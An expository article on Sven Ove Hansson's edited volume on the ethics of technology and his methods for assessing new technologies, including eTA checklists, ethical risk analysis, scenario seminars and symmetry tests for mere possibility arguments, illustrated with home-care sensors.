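# Sven Ove Hansson's "The Ethics of Technology: Methods and Approaches" and his methods for assessing new technologies

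## The book and the problem it addresses

*The Ethics of Technology: Methods and Approaches* is a collection of 15 chapters on how to assess the ethics of technologies, preferably before they come into wide use. Rowman & Littlefield International published it in March 2017 as a resource for students of the philosophy of technology, applied ethics and neighbouring fields. Its editor, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, was then professor of the philosophy of technology at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm and a past president of the Society for Philosophy and Technology.

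Hansson wrote the introduction (chapter 1), and the other chapters fall into four parts: perspectives, tools, emerging technologies and ethical reflections. The perspectives include international technology transfer, by Anthony Akubue, and distributive justice, by Hansson (chapter 4). Robert Rosenberger writes on phenomenology, the study of how people experience things, and Michael Davis on what the idea of a profession can add to the study of technology. Christine Rösch writes on sustainability. Under the usual definition, from the Brundtland report of 1987, development is sustainable if it meets the present generation's needs without depriving later generations of the means to meet theirs. Rösch finds this hard to apply in an assessment, and uses a scheme that divides sustainability into 15 substantial rules, one of which is to avoid unacceptable technological risks.

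The part on tools is the most practical. Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn covers the methodology of case studies, and Payam Moula and Per Sandin cover "ethical tools", which are structured aids to ethical deliberation. Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist covers responsibility analysis. Stefan Strauß explains privacy impact assessment, which examines how a system would affect people's privacy. In chapter 11, Hansson covers ethical risk analysis, which identifies who bears a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it.

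Three chapters deal with technologies still in development. Diane Michelfelder, Galit Wellner and Heather Wiltse work towards a method for feminist technology design, and Judith Simon discusses two programmes for bringing values into research and design. In the third, *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, Brey (2017) surveys how ethicists deal with a technology that has few products and hardly any users. If ethicists start early, developers can still change course, which they rarely can after spending billions. But ethicists then have little to go on except speculation.

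Brey sorts the approaches into five types. Generic approaches are limited to features the technology already has, which makes them reliable but means they identify few issues. Anticipatory approaches add forecasts or scenarios of future uses, and Brey includes among them ethical technology assessment, which Hansson developed with Elin Palm. Ethical risk analysis is a separate type because it focuses on risk. Experimental approaches treat the introduction of a technology as an experiment on society and examine the conditions under which that experiment is acceptable. Participatory approaches leave the verdict to the public or to stakeholders, with the ethicist in a supporting role. Brey favours the anticipatory type as the only one that promises a comprehensive view of the future, but he concedes that foresight studies have often been "completely off".

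### Why Hansson does not start from a moral theory

In chapter 1, Hansson first defines technology as tools and machines together with the skills, practices and rules that go with them. Aeronautical technology, for example, includes the way people fly and direct aircraft as well as the aircraft themselves. Anyone who studies only the hardware will miss technology's impact on society, particularly the ethical side of that impact.

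Hansson then asks whether the ethics of technology should consist in applying a moral theory. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most good, as measured numerically. Deontologists hold that acting rightly means fulfilling one's duties. Peter Singer, the best-known defender of the "application" view, uses utilitarianism to settle questions in bioethics much as an engineer uses mechanics. Hansson sees three obstacles to applying moral theories this way.

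Hansson describes three problems with basing practical ethics on a moral theory. The first is the theory choice problem. Moral philosophers tend to think that a single theory is correct, but after centuries of discussion they still disagree on which, so basing practical ethics on one of them is about as arbitrary as basing it on one religion. The second, the derivation problem, is that a theory plus the facts of a case seldom yields a definite answer. In bioethics, a utilitarian and a deontologist often agree on what to do, and two utilitarians may disagree vehemently, so knowing a philosopher's theory hardly helps to predict their verdicts. The third, the moral novelty problem, is that virtual reality, biotechnology and space travel raise questions that nobody had in mind when the theories took shape.

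The derivation problem seems the most damaging of the three. Even if philosophers disagree, one of them may be right, and a utilitarian could answer the point about novelty by saying that new cases require new calculations but no new principle. But if theories are too abstract to settle practical cases, agreeing on one would not help the assessor much. Hansson suggests reading the term "applied ethics" more loosely, as ethics put to use, which leaves open what part moral theory should play. The alternatives he considers are principlism, which works from several principles at once, and reflective equilibrium, in which one adjusts principles and judgements about cases to each other until they fit.

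### Checks on the ethicists, and the reviews

Chapter 15, the only one in the part on ethical reflections, is about the ethics of doing ethics of technology. Hansson (2016) had already raised the subject for ethics as a whole in *The Ethics of Doing Ethics*. Ethicists have examined the conduct of many other professions but have said little about their own. Yet Hansson considers a researcher's integrity more precarious in ethics than in most disciplines, and concludes that ethics needs even stronger procedural checks to protect it.

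The work can also harm people outside the discipline, either by promoting certain standpoints or by labeling one issue "ethical" and another not. Such labeling matters when assessing a technology, because others may treat any effect left off the list of ethical problems as purely technical. Hansson is less sure about positive duties. He writes that one can argue ethicists owe society a useful contribution, but that it is hard to say what this requires in practice. He ends with ten practical proposals.

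Martin (2018), in *Sven Ove Hansson (ed.): The Ethics of Technology. Methods and Approaches*, singled out the book's wider view of the subject for praise. Martin complained that others who present the field rely too much on professional codes, on the contrast between duty and utility, and on case studies in which a lone engineer faces a black-and-white dilemma. In Martin's view, the collection avoids this and gives engineers concepts for dealing with structural problems. A reviewer in the journal *Prometheus* was more guarded, writing that the book may contribute to a vocabulary that different disciplines can share. Bleyer (2019), in *Sven Ove Hansson (Hrsg.), The Ethics of Technology. Methods and Approaches*, reviewed it for *TATuP*, a German journal of technology assessment, the field in which the difficulties that concern Hansson first became clear.

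### Technology assessment and its retreat from prediction

Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's likely or possible effects on society, done to inform decisions about it. In *Future Technology*, part of a chapter for *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*, Hansson traces the term to Philip Yeager in 1966, who worked for the American congressman Emilio Q. Daddario. Daddario wanted Congress to have an agency that would identify the consequences of new technologies in advance, so that legislators could limit the bad ones and promote the good ones. The resulting Office of Technology Assessment began in 1972 and published more than 700 reports before it closed for political reasons in 1995.

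Technology assessment then became centred in Europe, where several parliaments set up their own assessment services. Germany has a particularly strong tradition, and its parliament's office dates from 1990. Switzerland, Denmark, the Netherlands, Austria and the European Parliament have similar bodies. Armin Grunwald, who heads the German office, says in an interview that assessors have increasingly involved citizens and stakeholders since the 1980s, and that they now take part in public debate and work with engineers as well as for politicians (Grunwald and Frigo (2026), in *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology*).

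Grunwald argued in 1999 that technology assessment and the ethics of technology each had strengths the other lacked. Ethicists tended to know too little about the technologies and about policy, while assessors tended to present their work as neutral and not to defend its value judgements. Hansson's methods draw on both fields.

Meanwhile, technology assessors became less ambitious. The field's founders had hoped to foresee harmful consequences early enough to prevent them. In *Dealing with Technological Uncertainty*, from the same *Companion* chapter, Hansson concludes that technology assessment never produced such predictions, though he credits it with useful contributions to public debate. He has given four reasons why the effects of technologies are hard to predict.

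One difficulty in assessing a new technology is that nobody knows the design of a device that does not exist yet. For example, researchers have proposed a nanoscale mechanism that doctors would inject into a patient and that would release a poison when it met a cancer cell. Until someone works out the details, nobody can say how well it would work or what side effects it would have. One can list possible features but cannot know whether the list is complete.

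It is also hard to predict how people will use a technology. The inventors of the internet do not seem to have foreseen its abuses. Some people even respond to better safety equipment by taking greater risks, which cancels part of the benefit, and often no one can tell beforehand whether they will.

New technologies also give rise to new social practices. Hansson gives the example of the telephone. In 1879 an official of the British Post Office told the House of Commons that the telephone would see little use in Britain, because the country had plenty of boys to carry messages. The official was intelligent and well informed, but the telephone conversation, a social invention, did not exist yet, so the telephone looked like an improved telegraph. Similarly, people first expected television to be useful for surveillance, and television programmes came years later.

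The remaining source of surprise is nature, because technologies interact with ecosystems and other complex natural systems that are unpredictable in practice. Greenhouse gases and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer are examples. Hansson's Swedish textbook *Teknik och etik* (2009) adds the car, which city dwellers welcomed because it would rid the streets of horse manure. Its own air pollution came to light several decades later. Social effects can be obscure even in retrospect. Hansson thinks it is almost impossible to establish whether television has made people more isolated, because one cannot separate its influence from the other changes of the time.

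These are all cases in which foresight failed, so they cannot show how often forecasters are right. Brey notes that foresight is more reliable over one to five years than over thirty. Still, Hansson's four sources of surprise are general features of new technologies, and better forecasting techniques would not remove them.

### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

Risk analysis, which also grew out of public unease about technology in the 1960s, works with probabilities instead of predictions. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) explains why it has little to offer on technologies that do not exist yet, starting with definitions from decision theory. A person decides under *risk* when she knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, like a gambler at a fair roulette wheel. She decides under *uncertainty* when she does not know the probabilities, or does not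 know them precisely enough. Textbooks usually assume that everything else about the situation is clear, but in real life it often is not. Hansson speaks of *great uncertainty* when other information is missing too, as it is for an explorer entering an unknown jungle. The person may not know her options, their possible consequences, whether she can trust the experts, or how to value the outcomes.

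Risk analysis works best for familiar technologies and well-defined dangers. To find the probability that an airbag in a particular car model will fail to open, analysts can collect accident statistics for that model. No such statistics exist for a substantially new model, so analysts rely on expert judgement and often treat the experts' estimates as if they were measured frequencies. Severe nuclear accidents have been too rare to provide statistics like these, and most reactor types have never had one.

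Even good data on components may not give the probability of an accident. Suppose that an accident happens only if two safety valves fail at the same time, and that experience shows each valve to fail with a probability of 1/500 a year. It is tempting to multiply:

1/500 × 1/500 = 1/250,000

This is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one valve doesn't make the failure of the other more likely. A fire could disable both, or a maintenance crew could make the same mistake twice. In general, the probability that both valves fail is the probability that one fails multiplied by the probability that the other fails *given that the first has failed*. If that second probability were 1/10 (an invented number), the result would be 1/5,000, fifty times the original estimate. If every cause of failure affected both valves together, the result would be 1/500, and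 the second valve would add no protection. An analyst cannot determine which of these figures is right from statistics on single valves.

Nobody can list every way in which a mine or a chemical plant might go wrong, and no one can assign a meaningful probability to "other, unforeseen accidents". Probabilistic models are also of little use for sabotage and terrorism, which depend on human intentions. Hansson objects that people nonetheless tend to treat decisions about dangerous technologies as decisions under risk, when most of them are decisions under uncertainty.

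In 2005, nanotechnology was a clear case of great uncertainty. Critics warned of implants that control behaviour and self-replicating machines that replace humanity, while enthusiasts promised cheap solar energy and the revival of frozen bodies. No one knew whether any of these things was feasible. Hansson observed that each camp recognised the uncertainty of the other's predictions but played down the uncertainty of its own. His later article *Coping with the Unpredictable Effects of Future Technologies* (2011) proposes giving up prediction and basing decisions on the systematic study of alternative future developments. This requires judging arguments that appeal only to what could happen.

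## Finding the ethical issues and the people affected

Even when assessors cannot predict what a technology will do, they can ask what kinds of ethical problems it might cause and for whom. Hansson uses ethical technology assessment (eTA) to find the issues, and ethical risk analysis (eRA) to examine the people involved in a risk and their different roles.

### Ethical technology assessment and its checklist

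Palm and Hansson (2006) proposed eTA in *The case for ethical technology assessment (eTA)*. They want ethicists to start early because new technologies often cause unfamiliar ethical problems, and society may take many years to absorb them. Palm and Törnqvist (2015) point out in *How to Integrate Ethical Aspects in a Technical Project Course* that developers are also more willing to change course while they have only a prototype. But an early assessment soon goes out of date, so Palm and Hansson ask for a continuing dialogue with the developers instead of a single verdict.

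*Ethical Impact Assessment and Conventional Impact Assessment* (Nielsen, Gurzawska and Brey, 2015) compares the ethicist's role in this dialogue to a sparring partner's. It describes eTA as a cheap alternative to a full technology assessment, without "crystal ball ambitions". The ethicist works from what people already know about the technology and may refer issues for more thorough study. Palm and Hansson also do not tie eTA to any particular moral theory, which fits Hansson's doubts about deriving practical verdicts from theories.

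The assessor works from a checklist of nine items. An assessor could apply it, for example, to a care provider's plan to install sensors that register movement, falls and blood pressure in the homes of elderly people who live alone. A nurse at a care centre would follow the readings and telephone when something looked wrong. Palm (2010) explains in *När vården flyttar hem till dig* ("When care moves home to you") that such systems let people who need constant supervision live by themselves for longer, but also send sensitive information from the home to a care unit, which can store it and combine it with other data.

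The items in the table are Palm and Hansson's. The questions and answers are illustrations.

| Item | A question to ask | In the home-care example |
|---|---|---|
| Dissemination and use of information | Who receives the information, and what may they do with it? | The care centre receives health data and might share them with an insurer. |
| Control, influence and power | Who gains power over whom? | Staff can see when the patient gets up, and may start to comment on it. |
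| Impact on social contact patterns | Who will meet less often? | Telephone calls replace visits that may have been the patient's main company. |
| Privacy | What can people no longer keep to themselves? | The sensors register visitors as well as the patient. |
| Sustainability | What does the technology consume and leave behind? | The devices need electricity, batteries and replacement. |
| Human reproduction | Does it affect whether or how people have children? | Nothing obvious. |
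| Gender, minorities and justice | Which groups gain or lose? | Patients who hear badly or speak the language poorly may get worse care. |
| International relations | Does it have effects across borders? | A foreign company may hold the data under another country's laws. |
| Impact on human values | Could it change what people think is important? | People may come to regard monitoring as a sufficient form of care. |

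One item on the checklist raises no issues here, and the assessor can dismiss it in a minute. Others need much more discussion. Palm's thesis, *The Ethics of Workspace Surveillance*, contains several essays on just two of them, privacy and power, as they apply to employees. Palm argues that job applicants are badly placed to defend their privacy because they depend on the employer more than the employer depends on them, so their consent to surveillance may not make it acceptable. An elderly person who can get home care only by accepting sensors is in a similar position. An assessor using the checklist would find this problem, but would have to look elsewhere for the argument about consent.

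### Objections to the checklist

Home nursing is also the main example in *Beyond checklists* (2015), a critique of eTA by Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek. They object that Palm and Hansson look only for adverse effects. An assessor who did this would miss that nurses who cannot see their patients cannot judge them hastily by appearance, which works against discrimination. The objection is fair, since Palm and Hansson do describe eTA as a tool for identifying adverse effects, but it is easy to meet. The nine items are subjects rather than harms, so an assessor who asks how telephone nursing affects minorities can find a benefit as readily as a harm.

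Kiran and colleagues raise a more difficult objection: people who use checklists judge new technologies by fixed principles, although technologies also change people's principles. The contraceptive pill separated sex from procreation and so contributed to the acceptance of same-sex relationships. An assessor who judged the pill by the sexual morality of its day would have relied on standards that the pill was about to weaken. Telecare can have subtler moral effects. A device that tells patients with chronic lung disease how much to exercise also makes them responsible for part of their own treatment.

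Palm and Hansson's list includes the impact on human values, and according to Nielsen and colleagues, they want the moral framework to develop along with the technology. But naming this impact gives no guidance on which values will change or whether a change would be for the better.

Kiran and colleagues also complain that ethicists who use checklists remain outside the development of the technology. This seems unfair to Palm and Hansson, who ask for a continuing dialogue with the developers, though it may be truer when a busy project team fills in a form. Kiran and colleagues' remaining complaint, that a universal list neglects differences between technologies and between users, is stronger. For example, some physicians refused to use telecare equipment, not because of how it worked, but because delegating part of their responsibility to a care centre reduced their professional autonomy.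 This objection could fit under "control, influence and power", but an assessor would probably need to know a good deal about medical practice to think of it.

Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, finds the method vague because Palm and Hansson do not say in detail what an ethicist needs to learn from developers and technology assessments, how to obtain that information, or how to base an ethical analysis on it. Brey also objects that the nine items omit autonomy, human dignity, informed consent and distributive justice. The complaint about justice is overstated, since the seventh item mentions it. The vagueness is the more serious fault, because the list could easily be extended. Brey proposes consulting engineers about the technology itself, and using existing forecasts and expert panels to identify the products and uses that may come of it. This would take more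 work than eTA and bring back some of the forecasting that Palm and Hansson wanted to avoid.

Sparrow (2023), in *Technology ethics assessment*, compares checklists with three other approaches. Lists of principles bring out the trade-offs but are usually too abstract to give guidance in a concrete case. Checklists give more guidance, but they either remain too general or need rewriting for every technology. Another approach is to bring the stakeholders together, though the powerful ones may dominate the discussion. Sparrow prefers a "Socratic" approach, in which designers answer open questions and cannot just tick issues off. Sparrow's questions emphasize power and conflicts of interest. One person can answer them in about an hour, and a group needs half a day or more.

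A Socratic list differs from a checklist largely in how people use it. Nine headings for discussion with developers are closer to Sparrow's questions than to a form with boxes. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, pairs a checklist with group discussion for this reason. Its checklist follows the seven requirements of a European assessment list for trustworthy AI. It is meant to help practitioners who do not know where to begin, and trainers do not expect them to find every issue.

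A little evidence from teaching suggests that such exercises work. Palm and Törnqvist used eTA and related methods in a Swedish engineering course in which about 30 students a year designed a secure mobile communication system for emergency services. Every group identified stakeholders and discussed the effects on them. Several groups were surprised to find ethical issues in a project that had looked neutral, and thought the assessment had improved their product. These are the teachers' own observations, with no comparison group, so they do not show that a checklist works better than unstructured discussion.

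### Who runs the risk, who benefits and who decides

Sparrow notes that it is hard to identify all the stakeholders before considering a technology's effects, which is a reason to go through the checklist before turning to the people affected. In standard risk analysis, the analyst weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and recommends the option with the best average. Hansson objects in *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007) that this disregards voluntariness, consent and justice. Two projects with the same expected number of deaths are rated equal, even if one would kill volunteers and the other would kill neighbours whom nobody asked.

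Hermansson and Hansson's three-party model of 2007 was meant to fill this gap. It has seven questions about the relations between the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who make the decisions. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* applies the model to a new type of nuclear plant. The analyst asks how far the people at risk benefit from it, whether the distribution of risks and benefits is fair, and whether redistribution or compensation could make it less unfair. The analyst also asks how far these people decide on the risk themselves, whether they have all the relevant information, and whether some of them cannot be informed. Most of these questions can be answered without knowing any probabilities, which makes the model useful under great uncertainty.

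Hansson returned to ethical risk analysis in chapter 11 of the 2017 book. The following year, Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, set out a procedure in three steps:

1. Identify the people concerned and sort them by role: risk-exposed, beneficiary or decision-maker. One person can have more than one role.
2. Classify the roles and their combinations in more detail, and pick out the combinations that are ethically problematic.
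3. Deliberate further, by weighing risks and benefits for each individual and by analysing distribution, rights and power.

A person can have one or more of the three roles of deciding, benefiting and running the risk, which gives seven possible combinations. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) contains a diagram of them, adapted from Hansson's article. Rollups are systems that process transactions outside a blockchain and then record the results on it. The paper identifies two combinations as especially troubling. In one, people decide and benefit without running the risk. These people have an incentive to take too many chances and are hard to hold to account. In the other, people run the risk but neither benefit nor decide.

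For the sensors in the home, an assessor might fill in the roles as follows. This too is an illustration.

| Party | Exposed to which risks? | How do they benefit? | What do they decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Falls that the sensors miss, loneliness, misuse of health data | Can live at home for longer | Whether to accept the sensors, perhaps with no real alternative |
| Family | The strain of answering alarms at night | Reassurance | Sometimes speak for the patient |
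| Nurse | Blame for failing to notice something over the telephone | Less travel | How to respond to an alarm |
| Care provider | Lawsuits and loss of reputation | Lower costs | Which system to buy, how many nurses to employ |
| Insurer | Very little | Smaller payouts, possibly data | Which forms of care to pay for |

In the second step, the insurer stands out because it decides and benefits but runs hardly any risk. The care provider looks better only because the table mixes different risks. For falls that the sensors miss, the patient gets hurt, and the provider is in much the same position as the insurer. Repeating the exercise for each important risk is therefore safer.

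Going through the combinations can also reveal people who were not on the list, such as those who run a risk without benefiting or deciding. A neighbour who visits every Tuesday is in this position, because the sensors register the visits. Another patient may be too, if the provider pays for the sensors by cutting back on everyone's home visits.

### A right that other considerations can override

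The third step rests on a view about when one person may expose another to risk. People routinely impose small risks on each other without consent, even though this seems wrong if it is wrong to harm people. Anyone who drives down a street, for example, puts the residents at a small risk without asking their permission. People accept such risks from each other because a ban would make ordinary life impossible and almost everyone gains from the mutual permission.

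*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, quotes Hansson's solution. Everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk, but this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of "an equitable system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage. The residents gain nothing from a stranger's drive to the shops, but they benefit from a system in which they too may drive and ambulances and delivery vans can reach them.

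The analysis of virus research adds the words "and only if" to Hansson's condition, which makes the principle much stricter. Under the original "if", membership of such a system is one way to justify a risk, and there may be others, such as an emergency. Adding "only if" excludes those others, so it would be wrong to endanger one bystander slightly to save a hundred strangers unless the bystander also stands to gain from a general practice of such rescues.

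Much also depends on how broadly one defines the system. A factory owner might justify nearly any emission by saying that people living next to the plant benefit from "the industrial economy". The word "equitable" rules out some of these excuses, since it is not enough for the neighbours to gain something if they bear most of the danger and others take most of the profit. However, it does not determine where to set the system's boundaries.

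In the home-care example, the principle separates two risks that the patient might seem to accept together. The risk that a sensor misses a fall can pass the test because it is part of an arrangement that lets the patient stay at home. The risk that the insurer uses the same data to raise the patient's premium does nothing for the patient's care. The provider could offer the sensors without sharing the data with the insurer, so the benefit of staying at home does not justify the risk of a higher premium.

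### Weighing, distribution, rights and power

Weighing for each individual differs from the usual practice in risk analysis, which is to accept an option if the sum of everyone's benefits exceeds the sum of everyone's risks. In medical trials, by contrast, ethics committees ask whether each participant's risk is worth taking for that participant. If bᵢ is the benefit to person i, and rᵢ the risk to the same person on the same scale, the two criteria are:

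- collective weighing: Σ(bᵢ − rᵢ) > 0
- individual weighing: bᵢ − rᵢ > 0 for every person i

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sensors replace some of the home visits for 100 patients. Ninety of them have a benefit of 5 and a risk of 1. The other ten have dementia and do not understand the telephone calls, so their benefit is 1 and their risk is 6. The collective result is 90 × 4 − 10 × 5 = 310, so a conventional analyst would approve the plan. It fails the individual test because ten people are worse off. The provider can keep the visits for those ten and still use the sensors for the other ninety.

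Such a calculation should include only benefits that people can count on. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which presents a method for justifying the use of an AI system, quotes Hansson as saying that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". If the care provider promises to spend its savings on more nurses, the benefit to patients is hypothetical until the provider has hired them.

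Even if every patient gains, most of the gain may go to the provider and the insurer. The distributional analysis covers this issue, and chapter 4 of Hansson's book is devoted to distributive justice. An assessor might ask whether patients in poor districts get sensors while those in rich districts keep their visiting nurses, and whether the provider should compensate relatives for answering alarms. According to the study of nuclear plants, what counts as fair depends on one's account of morality. Disagreements between moral theories, which Hansson hoped to keep out of practical assessments, therefore affect this analysis. A person who gives priority to the worst off and one who cares about the total benefit can fill in the same table of roles and still disagree about the sensors.

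Questions about rights include whether the patient can refuse the sensors without losing care, or have them switched off when visitors come. Questions about power include who can change the system if it works badly. The nurse may be the first to notice that it misses falls, but has no say in the purchase. Hansson also includes subsidiary roles in this step, such as those of experts and journalists. In the example, the provider would rely on engineers to say how often the sensors fail, so it matters whether those engineers work for the manufacturer.

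In his chapter for the 2017 book, Brey credits ethical risk analysis (eRA) with providing quantitative assessments that have an ethical basis. This doesn't fit Hansson's procedure well. Hansson leaves probabilities and severities to traditional risk analysis, which eRA should supplement and not replace, and reserves eRA for matters such as agency, personal relationships and justice. Brey also considers the focus on risk too narrow, because other effects deserve moral attention. One such effect is the new responsibility that the lung patients acquire for their own treatment. It would be odd to call this a risk, and a checklist may be the better way to find it.

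*Ethics and technology assessment* (Hansson, 2024), a chapter in a handbook edited by Grunwald, still recommends checklists and eRA, together with ethical matrices. A matrix is a table with a row for each group affected and a column for each ethical principle, so the assessor has to consider, for instance, how the sensors affect the nurse's autonomy. This supplies some of what Brey found missing from the nine items. *ECHO* (2025) adapts the matrix to the harms of AI systems. It distinguishes active stakeholders, who build or operate a system, from passive ones, who have no part in it but may suffer its effects. This is close to Hansson's distinction between those who decide and those who run the risk, but it leaves out those who benefit, so an assessor using it in the home-care example would be more likely to overlook the insurer.

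## Testing arguments about what a technology might do

Even when nobody can predict what a technology will do, an assessor can prepare for different things it might do. Hansson uses scenarios for this, each describing one possible future development. The assessor studies several scenarios before recommending a decision.

In *Assessing socially disruptive technological change* (2010), Carlsen, Dreborg, Hansson and three colleagues outlined a scenario method for technologies that could disrupt society. They started from the problem that technology and society change each other, as happened with the telephone. They proposed four principles to guide decisions on such technologies and found that no existing method satisfied them, although some had parts worth keeping.

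Their own proposal, *multiple expertise interaction*, combines three of these parts. An interdisciplinary group of experts assesses how the technology might develop, and external scenarios describe outside changes that could affect it. For the home-care sensors, the experts might ask whether future models could detect a stroke, while one scenario describes a severe shortage of nurses and another describes a strict new privacy law. Participants then discuss the alternatives in convergence seminars, which are designed to make people take more than one future seriously.

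A convergence seminar has three phases. Participants first divide into three groups, each discussing a different scenario. They then form three new groups, each with members from all the original ones, so that people who have considered different futures have to work out advice together. Finally, everyone meets for a summary discussion. Organisers tried the method in seminars on nanobiotechnology in Visby, Sheffield, Lublin and Porto. Participants wanted the technology to serve medicine, the environment and developing countries, but disagreed about how strictly to regulate companies. In a questionnaire, they reported that both the scenarios and the other participants had influenced their advice. The organisers had hoped for this influence, but it does not show that the advice was better than an ordinary discussion would have produced.

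Researchers are still working out which technologies need this kind of attention. In *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026) propose a new definition meant to identify technologies that need ethical analysis because they disrupt society.

### Mere possibility arguments

Someone who has worked through a set of scenarios will have heard many arguments that appeal only to what could happen. Hansson calls these *mere possibility arguments*. They draw a conclusion about what to do from the bare fact that an action could have a certain consequence, and they come in a negative and a positive version:

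| | Negative version | Positive version |
|---|---|---|
| What is possible | A can lead to B. | A can lead to B. |
| How to value it | B ought not to happen. | B ought to happen. |
| Conclusion | Therefore, nobody should do A. | Therefore, someone should do A. |

In Hansson's examples, A is the development of nanotechnology. B is a new means of mind control in the negative version and a device that clears plaque from the arteries in the positive version.

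Saying that something "can" happen sometimes leaves out what is known about how likely it is. Suppose a smoker who is warned that cigarettes can kill replies that, according to the newspapers, eggs and milk can kill too. The other person can answer that about half of all smokers die prematurely from smoking. This makes the warning a claim about probability, so the comparison with eggs and milk no longer works. For a technology that does not exist yet, there is often no such figure.

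A mere possibility of harm can be a good enough reason not to do something. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it might be loaded. He should put it down, even though nobody has any reason to think it is loaded. By contrast, Hansson is not persuaded by the argument that researchers should stop developing devices that carry drugs to a particular organ because the devices might prove toxic after years of use. The devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, whereas pulling the trigger has no comparable benefit.

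Anyone can produce an unlimited number of these arguments. Causal chains are so long and chaotic that almost any action could lead to social conflict and eventually to war, and so could almost any alternative, including doing nothing. Hansson would leave such a possibility out of the decision unless there is reason to think it more credible for one option than for the others. Without this test, people may consider only the possibilities that somebody happens to have mentioned, or only those that support what they already believe.

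### From the search for arguments to the scientific check

In 2011 Hansson arranged his tools for dealing with these arguments into a five-step procedure:

1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Examine them scientifically, which may make some more specific and refute others.
3. Apply two symmetry tests.
4. Judge how serious the arguments are by their novelty, their lack of limits in space and time, and their interference with complex systems.
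5. Use hypothetical retrospection to find a course of action that one can still defend later.

The search comes first because public debate may cover only one side. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson (2020) notes that this is especially likely when well-funded or passionate groups campaign for one view and nobody campaigns against it. The public may then believe that every possibility supports the same conclusion.

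The same article gives several examples of scientific checks. In 1969, some people feared that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would convert all ordinary water into more of itself and so end life on Earth. Its alleged properties made little chemical sense, and researchers soon showed that it did not exist. The fear that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the planet lasted longer, but particles from space with the same or higher energies constantly strike the Earth without doing so.

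The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism is harder to assess, because scientists cannot prove that a vaccine will never contribute to autism in anyone. But researchers have compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people and found no difference in autism rates, and no one has described a plausible mechanism. An unknown mechanism could exist, but unknown mechanisms could also make riding a merry-go-round cause autism or make the vaccine protect against it. Hansson concludes that people can disregard the possibility in practice.

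The last part of this reply applies both symmetry tests. If other childhood experiences are just as likely to cause autism, there is no reason to single out the vaccine. If the vaccine is just as likely to prevent autism as to cause it, the mere possibility of harm is no reason to refuse it.

### The two symmetry tests

The *test of alternative effects* looks for an opposite consequence of the same technology. Suppose someone argues against technology A because it can lead to a bad effect B. An opponent can defeat the argument by finding a good effect B′ that meets two conditions:

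- If A goes ahead, B′ is no less plausible than B.
- It is at least as urgent to bring about B′ as to prevent B.

Critics might oppose nanotechnology because it could lead to brain implants that control people's behaviour. Hansson replies that similar implants could help disabled people regain control of their movements and sensory contact with their bodies. When an argument supports a technology because it might have a good effect, the opponent looks for a possible bad effect instead.

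Insect-sized flying robots are a harder case. A critic might argue against developing them because armies could use them to attack. But governments could also use them to gather intelligence, and war may become less likely if rival states have reliable information about each other. The critic might answer that terrorists could also use the robots, and a defender might reply that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson does not try to settle this, but the test shows that both sides rely on disputable assumptions. Better intelligence may not prevent wars, and better weapons may not make them more likely or more destructive.

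The *test of alternative causes* is used to check whether the claimed effect depends on the technology. An opponent of the argument has to show that a similar effect is at least as plausible without the technology as the claimed effect is with it, and that it matters at least as much. Hansson applies this test to the "nano divide", the fear that nanotechnology will increase inequality between people with and without access to it. Such divides already exist in sanitation, food technology, medicine and computing. If governments stopped funding nanotechnology, the money might go to another technology that would also create a divide.

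This reply depends on what would happen without nanotechnology. A ban that freed money for clean water in poor countries might well reduce inequality, and then the argument would pass the test. An assessor therefore has to describe the alternative before applying the test. If the argument fails, the inequality is still a problem, but it should be addressed through policy on new technologies in general.

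The same test applies to promised benefits. Enthusiasts have argued for nanotechnology on the grounds that it could provide cheap desalination. But nobody knew which technology, if any, would do so, and it might be biotechnology instead. The hope of cheap fresh water may be a reason to fund research in general, but Hansson does not accept it as a reason to fund nanotechnology in particular until someone can outline a credible solution.

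The assessor should test counterarguments too, because an opponent can easily invent a possibility to set against any argument. Someone could tell the man with the pistol that pulling the trigger might reveal a manufacturing fault and save a customer's life. This is another mere possibility argument, and it fails the test of alternative causes because he could find the fault just as well with the pistol pointed at a sandbag.

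### What a tie shows

In their full form, Hansson's defeating arguments reverse the original conclusion, so an argument against A becomes an argument that A should go ahead. Hansson corrects this in a note for effects that are equally urgent, because a tie cancels the original argument without establishing the opposite conclusion. For example, if the medical use of brain implants exactly balances the danger of mind control, the comparison gives no reason to approve or reject the implants, and the decision has to rest on something else, such as their cost or the risks of surgery.

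Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, considers even this kind of reasoning weak and preliminary. Suppose someone rejects an option because it might end in disaster, and an opponent shows that the alternative might end in an equally bad one. Both have looked at only some of the possible effects, and a fuller analysis would make their exchange obsolete. Betz suggests treating such arguments as heuristics that help people build better arguments piece by piece. This seems compatible with Hansson's view of the tests, which he called a first beginning, intended to remove untenable arguments so that people could examine the rest in more detail.

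### Does plausibility bring probability back in?

Both tests compare how plausible two effects are, which looks like comparing their probabilities. If assessors could do that, they would hardly need a special method for mere possibilities. Hansson replies that the condition also holds when nobody can tell which effect is more plausible, so assessors do not have to estimate anything. The condition is meant to stop people from arguing about mere possibilities when they have evidence that one effect is more probable than the other.

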